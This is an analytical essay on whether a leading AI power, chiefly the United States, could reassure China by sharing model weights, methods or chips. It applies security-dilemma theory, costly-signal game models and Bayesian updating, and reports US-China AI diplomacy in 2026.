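# Sharing AI capabilities with a rival as a signal of benign intent

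## Why would a leading AI power need to prove that it means no harm?

Capability sharing is the voluntary transfer of AI know-how from one state to a rival. The leader, or the state ahead in AI, might share a trained model's weights (the numbers that make up the model, which anyone with enough computing power can run), its training methods, or something else that would help the recipient build its own models. States usually guard such things closely. The case for sharing some of them starts from an old problem in international politics. A state with a large lead in a powerful technology can frighten its rivals even when it intends them no harm, and frightened rivals may attack. By giving up part of its lead, a state might persuade a rival that it never meant to exploit that lead. The two states currently facing this question are the United States and China.

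### The security dilemma

Political scientists call the underlying problem the security dilemma, a term John Herz coined in 1950. No higher authority protects states, so each one looks after itself. The steps a state takes for its own safety, such as building missiles or fortifying a border, often make its neighbours less safe. The neighbours cannot see its motives, so they arm in response. The first state knows it meant no harm, so it takes their response as a sign of hostility and arms further. Two states that want only to be left alone can end up in an arms race or a war this way.

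AI makes motives especially hard to see. Suppose a state trains a model to find software flaws so it can repair its own power grid. The same model will find flaws in a rival's grid. An inspector with full access to the model would learn what it can do, but almost nothing about how its owner plans to use it. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' collection of expert papers, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspecting either would mean intruding on a state's military and economic secrets. They contrast this with nuclear technology, which has visible infrastructure and few uses.

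A milder version of the spiral already exists in trade policy. *The US and China are driven by their own insecurities* (Browne, 2026) describes tit-for-tat technology bans in which Washington has added humanoid robots, robot dogs and even robot lawn mowers to a list of prohibited Chinese products.

### Why a rival might strike first

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the fullest argument that an AI lead invites attack. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a rival should expect one of two outcomes if a state races to build superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks). The state may lose control of the system, which endangers everybody, or it may keep control and possibly acquire weapons that nobody else can match.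 Some of these weapons, such as a cyberweapon that could wreck a country's critical infrastructure in a single attack, would leave nuclear deterrence intact. Others would remove it by revealing the positions of submarines and mobile launchers or by stopping incoming missiles. A state with weapons that remove deterrence would hold a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could impose its will on all others and keep that position.

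A rival that expects either outcome loses by waiting, because its chance to interfere shrinks as the leader advances. So it may act early, with anything from covert operations that degrade a training run to physical strikes on datacentres. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They think it already describes the position of the AI superpowers, since sabotage is relatively easy. They hope the threat of sabotage will deter any state from bidding for dominance, and they do not predict a war.

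The rival's reasoning fits, roughly, into one line. Let *p* be the probability, in the rival's eyes, that the leader seeks dominance, and *q* the probability that the leader's AI would let it succeed. Let *L* be what the rival would lose in that event, *s* the chance that an attack on the AI project would prevent it, and *C* the cost of attacking, retaliation included. The rival gains by attacking when

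*p* × *q* × *s* × *L* > *C*.

If *L* is 100, *q* is 0.5 and *s* is 0.6 (invented numbers, for illustration), a covert cyberattack with a downside of 5 becomes worthwhile once *p* passes about 0.17. A missile strike with a downside of 20 needs a *p* of about 0.67. Moderate suspicion is therefore enough for sabotage, while preventive war, an attack made now to stop a rival from becoming too strong later, takes something closer to conviction.

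The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the same 2025 collection as Vaynman and Volpe, doubts that *q* is nearly so high. He argues that even artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks, would not end mutual vulnerability to nuclear weapons. A disarming first strike is enormously complex, and no one can rehearse it under real conditions. The defender can add decoys, randomise its movements, disconnect its systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a warhead. Even a state with a huge economic and conventional military advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. If Fearon is right and *q* is more like 0.05, then even the cyberattack in the example, with its low *C*, fails the test, however sure the rival is of the leader's bad intentions. Nuclear weapons also raise *C*, since anyone who bombs datacentres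 in a nuclear-armed country risks nuclear retaliation.

This is a strong answer to fears of conquest. It bears less directly on a cyberweapon that cripples a country without disabling its missiles, which is one of the things Hendrycks and his co-authors worry about. It also describes the true value of *q*, but governments act on the value they believe. Karl Mueller, another contributor, makes this distinction central. He argues that a disarming strike may be technically impossible, but the fear that a rival is close to being capable of one could still set off preventive action. Miles Brundage likewise warns that a state in this position may feel an "imperative to strike first". Sarah Kreps thinks the danger lies in the long, ambiguous period before general AI arrives, when governments can only guess at one another's progress. She suspects that a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage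 thinks speed itself is the hazard, because it leads companies and states to cut corners on safety and security.

Mueller sorts the ways of averting an attack into three groups, each of which changes a different term of the inequality. The leader can harden and hide its facilities, which lowers *s*. It can threaten retaliation, which raises *C* only if the leader can tell who attacked, and cyberattacks and sabotage are hard to trace. Or it can reassure and reward the rival, for example through transparency or technology-sharing agreements, the latter an option listed by Kreps and colleagues.

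A gift of AI capability could work in two ways. It might lower *p* by changing what the rival believes about the leader. It would also tend to lower *q*, because a rival with comparable models is harder to subordinate, whatever the leader intends. Only the change in belief is reassurance, which means convincing a rival that one's intentions are not hostile. Reassurance does not address the rival's fear that even a well-meaning leader might lose control of its system, and that fear is a motive for sabotage that does not depend on *p*.

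### Types, cheap talk and costly signals

In game theory, a player's type is a hidden trait that another player wants to learn. Here the leader has two possible types. A benign leader would not use superior AI to threaten the rival's survival or independence, while a dominance-seeking leader would use it to subordinate the rival if it could. The leader knows its own type, but the rival has to infer it from the leader's actions.

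Assurances do little to help, because a leader seeking dominance also benefits from its rival's trust and will declare peaceful intentions just as a benign one will. Such statements are cheap talk, since either type of leader can make them without giving anything up. To learn something, the rival needs a costly signal, an act requiring a sacrifice that one type is less willing to make than the other. This difference in willingness matters more than the size of the sacrifice. If a government publicly burned a billion dollars, and both types could afford it equally well and expected the same benefit from it, the rival would learn only that the leader is rich. In his model of reassurance, Andrew Kydd works out how large the sacrifice has to be.

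In the 1990s Fearon distinguished costly signals that tie the sender's hands, by penalizing the sender for backing down later, from those that sink a cost upfront. The political scientist Kai Quek later extended the list to four types.

A sender ties its hands when it incurs a cost only if it breaks its word. Someone who tells her friends that she has quit smoking, for example, will be embarrassed if they catch her with a cigarette. A sunk cost is paid up front and can't be recovered, like a non-refundable deposit on a wedding hall. Installment costs fall due over time. A man who rents a flat near his ailing father shows his commitment again with each month's rent. Reducible costs are also paid up front, but the sender can recover them through later conduct, as with an annual rail pass that saves money only if the buyer travels often.

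CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has applied the four mechanisms to AI. Its examples include public commitments to test models (tying hands), large investments in testing facilities (sunk costs), sustained verification and accounting of chips in datacentres (installment costs), and investment in models whose workings people can interpret (reducible costs). The centre defines a costly signal as one for which the sender loses something if it backs down. This definition fits tying hands well but sunk costs badly, because the sender bears a sunk cost whether or not it backs down.

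Capability sharing could take any of these forms. A public promise to share ties the leader's hands. Delivering a model's weights is a sunk cost, because no one can make the recipient give back every copy. A commitment to deliver each new model as it appears would create installment costs. A jointly run laboratory for testing models might be a reducible cost, if the leader recovers its outlay by continuing to work there with the rival.

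### What a leader could hand over

If the leader shares a model's weights, the recipient can run, test and modify the model without further help, and the leader cannot take it back. But the recipient learns only what the leader could do on one date, and the model becomes less valuable as newer ones appear.

A recipient that understands the leader's training methods can build its own model and then the next one, so sharing them gives away some of the leader's future lead as well as its present one. Methods are also harder to check than weights. A recipient can run a set of weights and see how well the model performs, but it may take months to discover that a description of the methods omits an important step. Data is also hard to check, because the recipient can examine what it receives but not what the leader kept back. Data is also of little use without the methods and computing power to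 train on it.

Chips are physical goods, and an input to AI rather than know-how. Officials can count them, deliver them in batches and stop the deliveries, so the leader keeps leverage over the recipient that it would lose by handing over weights. The value of weights also depends on chips. Hendrycks and colleagues expect national power to depend on both the capability of AI systems and the number of chips available to run them. A leader could also offer only access, letting the recipient send questions to a model that stays on the leader's own computers. Access gives away the least, and the leader can withdraw it quickly.

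### The United States and China in 2026

In 2026, American officials were willing to talk to China about AI but not to give it their best technology. During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol for AI safety, which he thought was possible only because the United States was ahead. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026) reported his remark along with a Commerce Department estimate that a leading Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the American frontier. The talks had a narrow purpose. Semafor reported that Bessent wanted best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. Trump had announced that China could buy certain chips, but Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it would be "dumb" to sell cutting-edge technology to a country that could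 copy it and leap ahead. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai took Rubio's comment as a sign that Washington's outlook had not softened. Trump had earlier said of Nvidia's most advanced processor, "We don't give (the Blackwell) chip to other people", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Trump Says China, Other Countries Can't Have Nvidia's Top AI Chips*.

China's official position is that AI ought to be shared. In June a commentary in People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, warned against an "AI Iron Curtain" (South China Morning Post, *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says*). Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in May to set up a government-level dialogue on the technology. In July Xi told a Shanghai conference that AI should not be "a solo performance by any single country", and objected to American restrictions (PBS, *China's Xi calls for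 more global efforts to guide AI*, 2026). A state that is behind in AI has good reason to favour sharing whatever its intentions, so these statements don't credibly signal China's intentions.

In early August Bloomberg reported that officials in Beijing had said privately that they were growing anxious about Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic with strong cyberattack and defence abilities. They feared that the United States could use it as an offensive weapon, and they asked why Anthropic was denying China access for normal purposes, according to the extract in OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi*. The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons ahead of Xi's visit* adds that they had no immediate plan to act against American developers but were preparing countermeasures, including sanctions, in case Washington moved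 against Chinese AI companies.

This is an example of the security dilemma. Chinese officials saw a capability they could not inspect and took the refusal of access as a possible clue to its purpose. But the refusal is weak evidence of intent, because a benign leader worried about misuse or theft would refuse access just as a leader seeking dominance would. The refusal also came first from a company. Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled firms the year before, citing American national security. The US government then imposed its own export restrictions on Mythos in June, partly out of concern that a group with links to China had reached the model, according to Clubic's *Un groupe lié à la Chine aurait accédé au modèle IA* (2026). A rival trying to judge the leader's intent therefore has to decide whether to look at the company's behaviour, the government's, or both.

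The tone had hardened by the end of August, when Yuyuantantian, a social media account tied to Chinese state television and often used to signal official thinking, said the United States must prove that its own companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before any substantive talks. According to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), the post described American proposals for "control" as an attempt to make China accept an order that American companies had partly defined. Some Chinese engineers distrusted the companies too. In a blog post that spread widely in September, a DeepSeek researcher argued that everyone should have cheap access to the most advanced AI and wrote, "I don't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to do that" (translated by Zhang in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, 2026).

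Xi came to Washington on 24 September for a three-day summit. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthrough, but the two governments agreed to open a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. Such a channel could help one side explain in an emergency that a runaway system is an accident. But it transfers no capability, and a leading AI power would welcome it whether or not it meant harm.

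Trump ruled out going further as the summit ended. "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot," he told reporters on 26 September, adding, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports both remarks, along with his comment that he and Xi had not spent much time on the subject. In May, Bessent had credited the American lead with making talks possible, but Trump treated it as a reason to keep the technology closed. On 29 September he said that working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that on 2 October he rejected further calls for cooperation while announcing a voluntary accord among six American technology firms.

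Trump sounded warmer about working with China on AI in November. Officials planned talks on AI safety before he and Xi met again, according to Sorace and Price (2026), in *Trump, Xi to discuss AI risks as US-China tech rivalry intensifies*. On 18 November Trump gave Fox News an interview from Shenzhen, which the White House's *ICYMI* (2026) promoted as covering China and "super intelligence", his administration's new name for AI. By 20 November he was saying that he and Xi wanted to work together on AI safety rules, according to a brief News Made Clear report, *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026). If that holds, it reverses what he said in late September about governing AI with China, but not his refusal to open up the technology, since the two countries could agree on safety rules without either handing over a model.

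## When can sharing tell a benign leader from one that seeks dominance?

A rival can learn about a leader's intent from a gift of AI capability only if a dominance-seeking leader would be less willing to make it than a benign one. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) works out when distrustful states can meet this kind of condition, and Kydd's 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, extends the argument. His subject was the Cold War, but the model carries over to AI fairly well. However, it depends on an assumption about which type of leader has more to lose by giving something up, and that assumption can fail when a benign leader is frightened.

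### Kydd's model of reassurance

The model's two players are states, each either benign or hostile. Each state knows its own type but not the other's. Kydd defines a state's trust as the probability it assigns to the other being benign. In this model, a leader that seeks dominance is hostile, and so is a recipient that would use shared AI against the leader.

Each state either cooperates, say by scrapping some of its missiles, or defects by keeping them. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out a simple version of the game with these payoffs:

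| Outcome for a state | If it is benign | If it is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Both states cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects and the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both states defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates and the other defects | −1 | −1 |

A benign state would rather return the other's cooperation than exploit it, and a hostile state has the opposite preference. Otherwise they are alike. Both lose the same amount when the other side exploits them, because both care about their own security.

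If the two states met only once, a benign state would cooperate only when its trust was at least 0.5. Two benign states that each had a trust of 0.4 would face a security dilemma, in which both would defect although both would have preferred mutual cooperation.

In Kydd's model, the two states interact twice. The stakes in the first round are α times the stakes in the second, so a small α might represent a modest arms agreement that comes before a major one. The states move simultaneously in the first round, then each sees what the other did, revises its beliefs and moves again.

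Suppose that benign states cooperate in the first round and hostile states defect, and that any state that defects gets no cooperation in the second. If a hostile state pretends to be benign by cooperating in the first round, it lowers its payoff by α whichever type it faces, since it gets 1 instead of 2 against a cooperator and −1 instead of 0 against a defector. But if the other state is benign, the hostile state can then exploit it in the second round and get 2. With trust at *t*, the average gain from this is 2*t*, so a hostile state gains nothing overall by pretending when α is at least 2*t*.

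A benign state is after a prize of the same size, because mutual cooperation in the second round is worth 2 to it. But its first move costs less. It loses α if the other state turns out to be hostile and gains α if the other is benign, for an average cost of α(1 − 2*t*). When trust is below 0.5, the two types therefore behave differently as long as

2*t* ≤ α ≤ 2*t* / (1 − 2*t*).

With trust at 0.2, for instance, α has to lie between 0.4 and about 0.67 for the game to have a separating outcome, in which the two types act differently and so reveal themselves. If the stakes are lower, hostile states imitate benign ones at least some of the time. If they are higher, benign states are too afraid to cooperate and everybody defects. That is a pooling outcome, in which both types act alike and nobody learns anything. Both types can also pool by cooperating. When trust is high and the first round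 is trivial, hostile states cooperate in the first round and defect in the second.

Kydd's central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are willing to risk more for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states are. This condition always holds with the payoffs above, since α(1 − 2*t*) is smaller than α whenever there is any trust, so a suitable first step always exists. Kydd wrote in the book that benign states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with", which Yoder and Haynes quote as the emphatic version of his view.

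Kydd was answering offensive realists, who hold that states have to assume the worst about one another. They describe a "Goldilocks problem" in which a gesture safe enough for a nervous benign state to make is also safe enough for a hostile state to fake, while one too risky to fake is too dangerous to make. They say that the range of stakes Kydd describes, where a benign state would make the gesture and a hostile one would not, rarely exists.

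But the gap gets very small when trust is low. With trust at 0.1, α must lie between 0.2 and 0.25, and with trust at 0.05, between 0.10 and 0.11. A government with only a rough idea of what an AI capability is worth to itself, and a rougher idea of what it would be worth to a hostile version of itself, could easily miss a range that narrow. Yoder and Haynes also found that laboratory subjects cooperated less often than the model predicts.

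The model also does not imply that mistrust is usually a mistake. In Kydd's account, the West was largely right to distrust the Soviet Union during the Cold War. A rival is right to fear a leader that seeks dominance, and a good signal is one that such a leader would choose not to send.

### An example with numbers for AI

Sharing AI is more lopsided than Kydd's game, because the leader can give up its lead but the recipient can offer little of the same kind in return. A simpler model with one sender and one observer captures most of what matters. The example below is hypothetical, and nobody has estimated its numbers.

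Suppose the whole AI lead is worth 3 to a benign leader, which uses it for prosperity and protection, and 10 to a dominance-seeking leader, which also hopes to use it to subordinate the rival. The rival's trust is worth 5 to a benign leader, because a rival that trusts it won't sabotage its datacentres. That trust is worth 6 to a dominance-seeking leader, which also gains from the rival being less vigilant.

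Let *s* now stand for the fraction of the lead that the leader gives up (and no longer for the chance that an attack succeeds). Giving it up costs a dominance-seeking leader 10*s* and a benign leader 3*s*. The types separate if the gift costs the dominance seeker at least as much as trust is worth to it, and costs the benign leader no more than trust is worth to it:

10*s* ≥ 6 and 3*s* ≤ 5.

The first condition requires *s* to be 0.6 or more. The benign leader meets the second even if it shares its whole lead. It would prefer to share no more than it must, so it would share 0.6 of its lead, lose 1.8 and gain trust worth 5.

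Giving away half the lead would not show that a leader is benign, because a leader that seeks dominance would also give up 5 to gain trust worth 6. Such a gift would not win the trust of a rival that understood this. A benign leader would lose only 1.5 by giving half, and it could prove that it is benign by giving up another 0.3.

More generally, sharing can tell the two leaders apart if the benign leader values trust more, relative to its lead, than the dominance seeker does. Here the ratio is 5 to 3 for the benign leader and 6 to 10 for the dominance seeker, so sharing can separate them even though the dominance seeker values trust more in absolute terms.

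The 0.6 depends on two simplifications. First, the example fixes the value of trust to a dominance seeker at 6, however much it has given away. Some of that value presumably comes from having a lead to exploit while the rival is off guard. If the value of trust shrank in proportion to the remaining lead, a gift of 0.375 would be enough. Second, the example assigns equal value to every part of the lead, which would be wrong if most of the value lay in reaching a decisive strategic advantage.

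### How much should the rival's belief change?

In the best case, sharing fully separates benign leaders from those that seek dominance. More often, some dominance-seeking leaders will imitate benign ones by sharing, because they differ in how much they want trust or how patient they are. The rival can still learn something from seeing a leader share, and can use Bayes' rule to work out how much to change its belief about the leader's intent.

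Suppose the rival initially thinks the leader is benign with probability 0.4. Suppose also that benign leaders always share and dominance-seeking leaders share half the time. Out of every 100 such leaders, 40 are benign and share, and 30 of the 60 dominance seekers also share. A leader that shares is therefore benign with probability 40/70, or 0.57. If dominance seekers always shared, the probability would stay at 0.4. If they shared one time in ten, it would be 0.87.

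Whether a rise from 0.4 to 0.57 is useful depends on what the rival would do with its doubts. In the earlier example of a rival deciding whether to attack, a cyberattack became worthwhile once the probability that the leader sought dominance passed about 0.17, and a missile strike once it passed about 0.67. Here that probability drops from 0.6 to 0.43. The missile strike was already unattractive and the cyberattack still pays. To bring the figure below 0.17 by changing beliefs alone, the gift would have to be one that dominance-seeking leaders imitated no more than about 13% of the time. (A gift this large would also make dominance less achievable, which discourages an attack in its own right.)

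The same rule applies to a refusal. Suppose benign leaders share one time in ten and dominance seekers never do. A refusal then lowers the rival's belief that the leader is benign only from 0.4 to 0.375. The refusal to share Claude Mythos was weak evidence for this reason too. But a transfer would be strong evidence that the leader is benign, since in this example only a benign leader would make one.

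### Does a dominance-seeking leader really value its lead more?

The example works because the lead is worth 10 to a leader that seeks dominance and only 3 to a benign one. A leader that wants to subordinate its rival would value the lead highly as a means to do that. But a benign leader may also value its lead highly, as protection from the state it is thinking of helping.

Suppose a benign leader values its lead at 1 if the recipient is benign and at 11 if the recipient is hostile. If it thinks there is a 20% chance of hostility, it values its lead at 3, as above. If it thinks the chance is 80%, it values its lead at 9 and will give up at most 5/9 of it, or about 0.56, which is less than the 0.6 needed to deter a dominance seeker. A gift between those two figures would appeal only to a leader that sought dominance, so a rival that knew the numbers should find it alarming.

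But in Kydd's model, hostile states value their security too, so a rival that frightens a benign leader should frighten a dominance-seeking leader just as much. The dominance seeker valued its lead at 10, with 3 for protection and 7 for the chance to subordinate the rival. If fear raises the value of protection from 3 to 9 for both types, the dominance seeker's lead is worth 16, and it will refuse to give up even 0.4 of it. Sharing can then separate the two types again, with a smaller gift than before.

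| What the leader fears | Value of the lead (benign, dominance-seeking) | Smallest gift that deters a dominance seeker | Largest gift a benign leader would make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither type fears the recipient much | 3, 10 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Only the benign type fears it | 9, 10 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Both types fear it equally | 9, 16 | 0.38 | 0.56 |

The argument therefore depends on a narrower assumption than it first seemed to. A benign leader may value its lead highly, as long as a dominance seeker in the same position would have the same fears and also want to dominate.

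That seems plausible to me as a rough rule about one government with two possible sets of aims; still, the fears need not match.

A government that seeks dominance may think its rival is weak and easily handled, while a benign but cautious one may worry about everything that could go wrong. The rival can't observe these fears or the government's intent. Marco Rubio's objection to selling China cutting-edge technology would appeal to both a frightened benign leader and one that seeks dominance.

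Sharing makes more sense for a leader that thinks its rival is frightened than for one that thinks its rival is predatory. If the leader worries that the recipient will attack out of fear, trust becomes more valuable along with the lead. If trust were worth 8 to the benign leader instead of 5, it would give up as much as 0.89 of a lead worth 9, and a gift of 0.6 would work again. If the leader worries that the recipient is predatory, reassurance won't help, and sharing arms an enemy. Kydd's game allows for both possibilities by making both states' types uncertain.

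### Why goodwill is harder to signal than resolve

The frightened benign leader illustrates a wider difficulty. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) compares reassurance with the signals states send in coercive bargaining, such as a dispute over an island. Each side in coercive bargaining wants to look more determined to fight than it may be, whereas a state offering reassurance wants its goals to look more compatible with the other's. Scholars mostly agree that states can signal determination, but a prominent group thinks signalling goodwill is nearly impossible. Yoder argues that reassurance can work but faces obstacles that bargaining does not.

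One obstacle is that reassurance usually requires honest leaders to give something up. A president who publicly vows to defend an island gives up nothing if he means it, because he never expects to back down. Promises of restraint rarely work as well, because hawkish voters are unlikely to punish a leader for breaking a promise to a rival. Yoder cites experiments in which the public penalised broken assurances less than broken threats, or not at all. A promise to share AI would therefore only weakly constrain an American president.

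That leaves signals that require an upfront sacrifice, which also work better for bargaining than for showing goodwill. A state that builds up its army to show resolve still has the army afterwards, whereas one that shows goodwill by cutting its forces or passing up an easy chance to expand becomes more vulnerable to the rival and to third parties. Similarly, a leader that shares capabilities loses part of its advantage over the recipient and over any other state that obtains a copy. It can't avoid this by insisting on a fair exchange. Yoder points out that arms control and economic ties have to favour the receiver to be credible, since a hostile state would gladly sign a deal that left it relatively stronger.

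If benign leaders are reluctant to give up their lead, they will send weaker signals, which leaders seeking dominance will be willing to copy. In the example, a benign leader that values its lead at 9 might share only half of it. A dominance seeker that values its lead at 10 would do the same, so the rival couldn't tell which kind of leader it faced.

### What changes when the lead is growing

Shifts in power make reassurance harder and threats more believable. A rising state may behave well now only because stronger states constrain it, and those constraints will loosen as it grows. A state with hostile aims also has a strong motive to hide them, since revealing them early could provoke opposition that stops its rise. Yoder's example is China in the early 2000s, which had shown little sign of wanting to overturn the existing order. American observers knew that a China with hostile aims would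 have been just as cooperative while it depended on Western markets.

In bargaining, the same growth in power helps the sender. A rising state that is willing to fight today will be more willing tomorrow. One that isn't willing has good reason to give way and wait until it is stronger, so the other side should take a rising state's threats seriously.

In AI, the rising state is the one whose relative position is improving, which may or may not be the leader. If the American lead over China is shrinking, China has less reason to worry about American intentions because it will be less vulnerable later. If the lead is growing, China has much more reason to want reassurance, but American gestures are harder to believe. A leader that seeks dominance and has a growing lead would value trust partly because it gives the leader more time. If this raises the value of trust from 6 to 12, and the whole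 present lead is worth only 10, the leader could hand over every model it had and still gain overall, as long as it kept the means to build another lead.

This is a reason to consider what the leader shares as well as how much. If the rival is worried about next year, sharing training methods is more informative than sharing weights, because it reduces the leader's future lead. A benign leader also loses more by sharing methods.

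### What is the gift about?

A rival must also work out which of the leader's aims a gift reflects. States can agree on some issues and clash on others, and Yoder argues that a state with hostile aims will try to obscure which are which by attributing its unfriendly acts to issues the other side cares little about. Nazi Germany did this in the 1930s when it presented its aggression as an effort to reunite ethnic Germans. This is less of a problem in bargaining, because a state that wants concessions does best by being open about which ones it wants most. In the 1960s the United States indicated that it would give way over Czechoslovakia, which made its commitment to Berlin more believable.

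The intent behind friendly acts can be just as hard to judge. If Washington approved a sale of AI chips to China, it might want to reassure Beijing, or it might just as easily want revenue for an American company. If it shared a medical model, Beijing could reasonably conclude that the United States wished Chinese patients well, yet learn nothing about what it intended to do with cyberweapons. Sharing reveals more about intent when it involves the capability that the rival fears, but that is also the capability a benign leader will be most reluctant to share.

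According to Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*, Roseanne McManus and her coauthors argue that domestic policies are often better than foreign ones for building trust between rivals, because they can reveal a state's intentions without exposing it to exploitation. Instead of sharing capabilities, for example, a leader might pass laws that restrict its own military's use of AI. Such laws would give the rival nothing to use against the leader. But they would be easier to reverse than a transfer of weights, and much of what a military does with AI is secret.

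### A recipient that stays on its guard

The recipient can make a gift more informative by staying somewhat guarded. Yoder suggests that a state facing a rising power could keep up limited containment whatever that power does. A hostile power then gains less by pretending to be benign, because it meets some resistance either way.

Suppose the recipient keeps half of its precautions even after it receives a gift, so that its trust is worth half as much to either type of leader. For the rising dominance seeker above, the value of trust falls from 12 to 6, and giving up 0.6 of its lead to fake benign intent is again not worthwhile. A benign leader that values its lead at 3 would still make the gift, giving up 1.8 for trust now worth 2.5. But its net gain drops from 3.2 to 0.7, so a little more caution from the recipient would lead it to withhold its models. The frightened benign leader still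 can't distinguish itself by sharing. With its lead worth 9 and trust worth only 2.5, it would share no more than 0.28, while an ordinary dominance seeker, for which trust is now worth 3, would share up to 0.3.

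## Does the signal survive if the leader expects overwhelming superiority?

In the earlier examples, a dominance-seeking leader valued its lead at 10 and the rival's trust at 6. If the leader expects AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage, dominance could be worth far more. A leader that values dominance at 100 would give up 10 today to reach it without interference, so its rival would learn very little from the sacrifice.

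*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could do so easily. Most of the usual costly signals fail in the hardest version of this problem, where the rival is sure that the United States will gain such an advantage.

### Why promises made now may not bind later

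Patell and Guest call one obstacle the power shift problem. Costs that matter greatly to a government today seem trivial compared with what it could gain from dominance, and other states become less able to enforce its commitments as its power grows. States normally keep agreements partly because they will need one another's trade and cooperation later. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Oscar Delaney (OscarD, 2025) points out that a state with a decisive advantage is by definition one that the international community can't meaningfully constrain. Its compliance with earlier agreements would then depend on its goodwill.

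Even a leader with overwhelming superiority would have some reasons not to dominate its rival. A government might prefer being admired for its prosperity to ruling the world as a tyrant, though Patell and Guest doubt that this preference would be enough by itself. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* questions whether the United States would bother to subdue China even if it were sure to win. A confrontation could draw resources away from a booming economy and end profitable trade, and a few surviving Chinese warheads could still reach American cities. The net gain from dominance may therefore be much smaller than the phrase "decisive advantage" suggests.

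The other obstacle is the type shift problem. A leader that is benign when it sends the signal may no longer be benign by the time it gains overwhelming superiority. New people may take office, or the same people may want different things once dominance is within reach. Even if the signal perfectly revealed the leader's current intentions, the rival would still have to guess at those of a later government.

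### Patell and Guest's game

Their game adapts two older models of conflict: Fearon's model of costly signals and the model in *War as a Commitment Problem*, in which Robert Powell argued in 2006 that large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war.

Chance first makes the leader either benign or dominance-seeking, and only the leader knows which. The leader then chooses a signal of size *m*. The rival sees the signal and either attacks, which ends the game, or waits. If it waits, the leader acquires a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

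Each side loses *C* in an attack. If the leader exploits its advantage, the rival loses *L*, which is more than *C*. A dominance-seeking leader gains *D* by exploiting, while a benign one gains nothing. If the leader holds back, both sides get zero, apart from the loss caused by the signal. The rival would therefore like to attack a dominance seeker and leave a benign leader alone.

Suppose the signal is a sunk cost, which the leader bears whatever happens next. It separates the types only if a benign leader sends it and a dominance seeker doesn't. The rival then attacks only a leader that hasn't sent it.

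A benign leader gets −*m* if it signals and −*C* if it doesn't, so it signals only if *m* ≤ *C*. A dominance seeker gets *D* − *m* if it signals, because it can exploit its advantage later, and −*C* if it doesn't, so it declines to signal only if *m* ≥ *C* + *D*. Since *D* is positive, no value of *m* meets both conditions.

If *C* is 20 and *D* is 100, for example, a benign leader will give up as much as 20 to avoid an attack, but a dominance seeker will give up as much as 120 because it also wants the prize that comes afterwards. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since the leader must bear them however it behaves.

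Delivering a model's weights is a sunk cost, but this proof does not rule out sharing as a signal, because it assumes that both types lose the same amount by signaling, as they would by burning money. A dominance seeker can lose more by sharing than a benign leader does. In the earlier example it lost 10 for every 3 that a benign leader lost, but here the ratio must be at least six to one, because a benign leader must lose no more than 20 and a dominance seeker at least 120. A dominance seeker is unlikely to lose that much from a gift unless the gift also damages its chance of dominance.

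### When tying hands works

A leader that ties its hands incurs the penalty *m* only if it goes on to exploit its advantage. If *m* is at least as large as *D*, a dominance seeker gains nothing by exploiting, so both types make the commitment and keep it. In this pooling outcome, the rival still can't tell which type it faces, but it doesn't need to, because neither type will exploit its advantage. It is difficult, though, to find a penalty of 100 that the leader couldn't escape after it became dominant.

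In the basic game, tying hands can't also reveal the leader's type. A dominance seeker can always make the same commitment as a benign leader and then decide whether breaking it is worthwhile. At worst it holds back and gets zero, which is better than being attacked.

Patell and Guest find a separating outcome only when they add a cost, *r*, that a dominance seeker suffers if it leaves its advantage unused. It might fear, for instance, that the rival would build powerful AI of its own and catch up. A dominance seeker then refuses to make the commitment if

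*m* ≥ *C* + *D* and *r* ≥ *C*.

With the numbers above, the penalty must be at least 120 and the fear must be worth at least 20. It is hard to picture a leader so worried about an unused advantage that it would prefer a war now, while a benign leader in the same position had no such worry. The game also ends with the attack, but a real leader would probably face the same rival after the war, with the same reasons to fear it.

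Even a signal that perfectly distinguished benign leaders from aggressive ones could fail if intentions change later. If a benign leader has a probability *d* of turning aggressive before its advantage arrives, the rival expects to lose *d* × *L* by waiting, and it will wait only if this is no more than *C*. With *L* at 100 and *C* at 20, the rival will wait only if *d* is at most 0.2. A 5% risk each year would push *d* above 0.2 within five years.

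### Escrow and foreclosure

Patell and Guest's main idea for a penalty that survives the power shift is escrow. The leader gives something valuable to a third party and gets it back only if it keeps its promise, which makes escrow a reducible cost.

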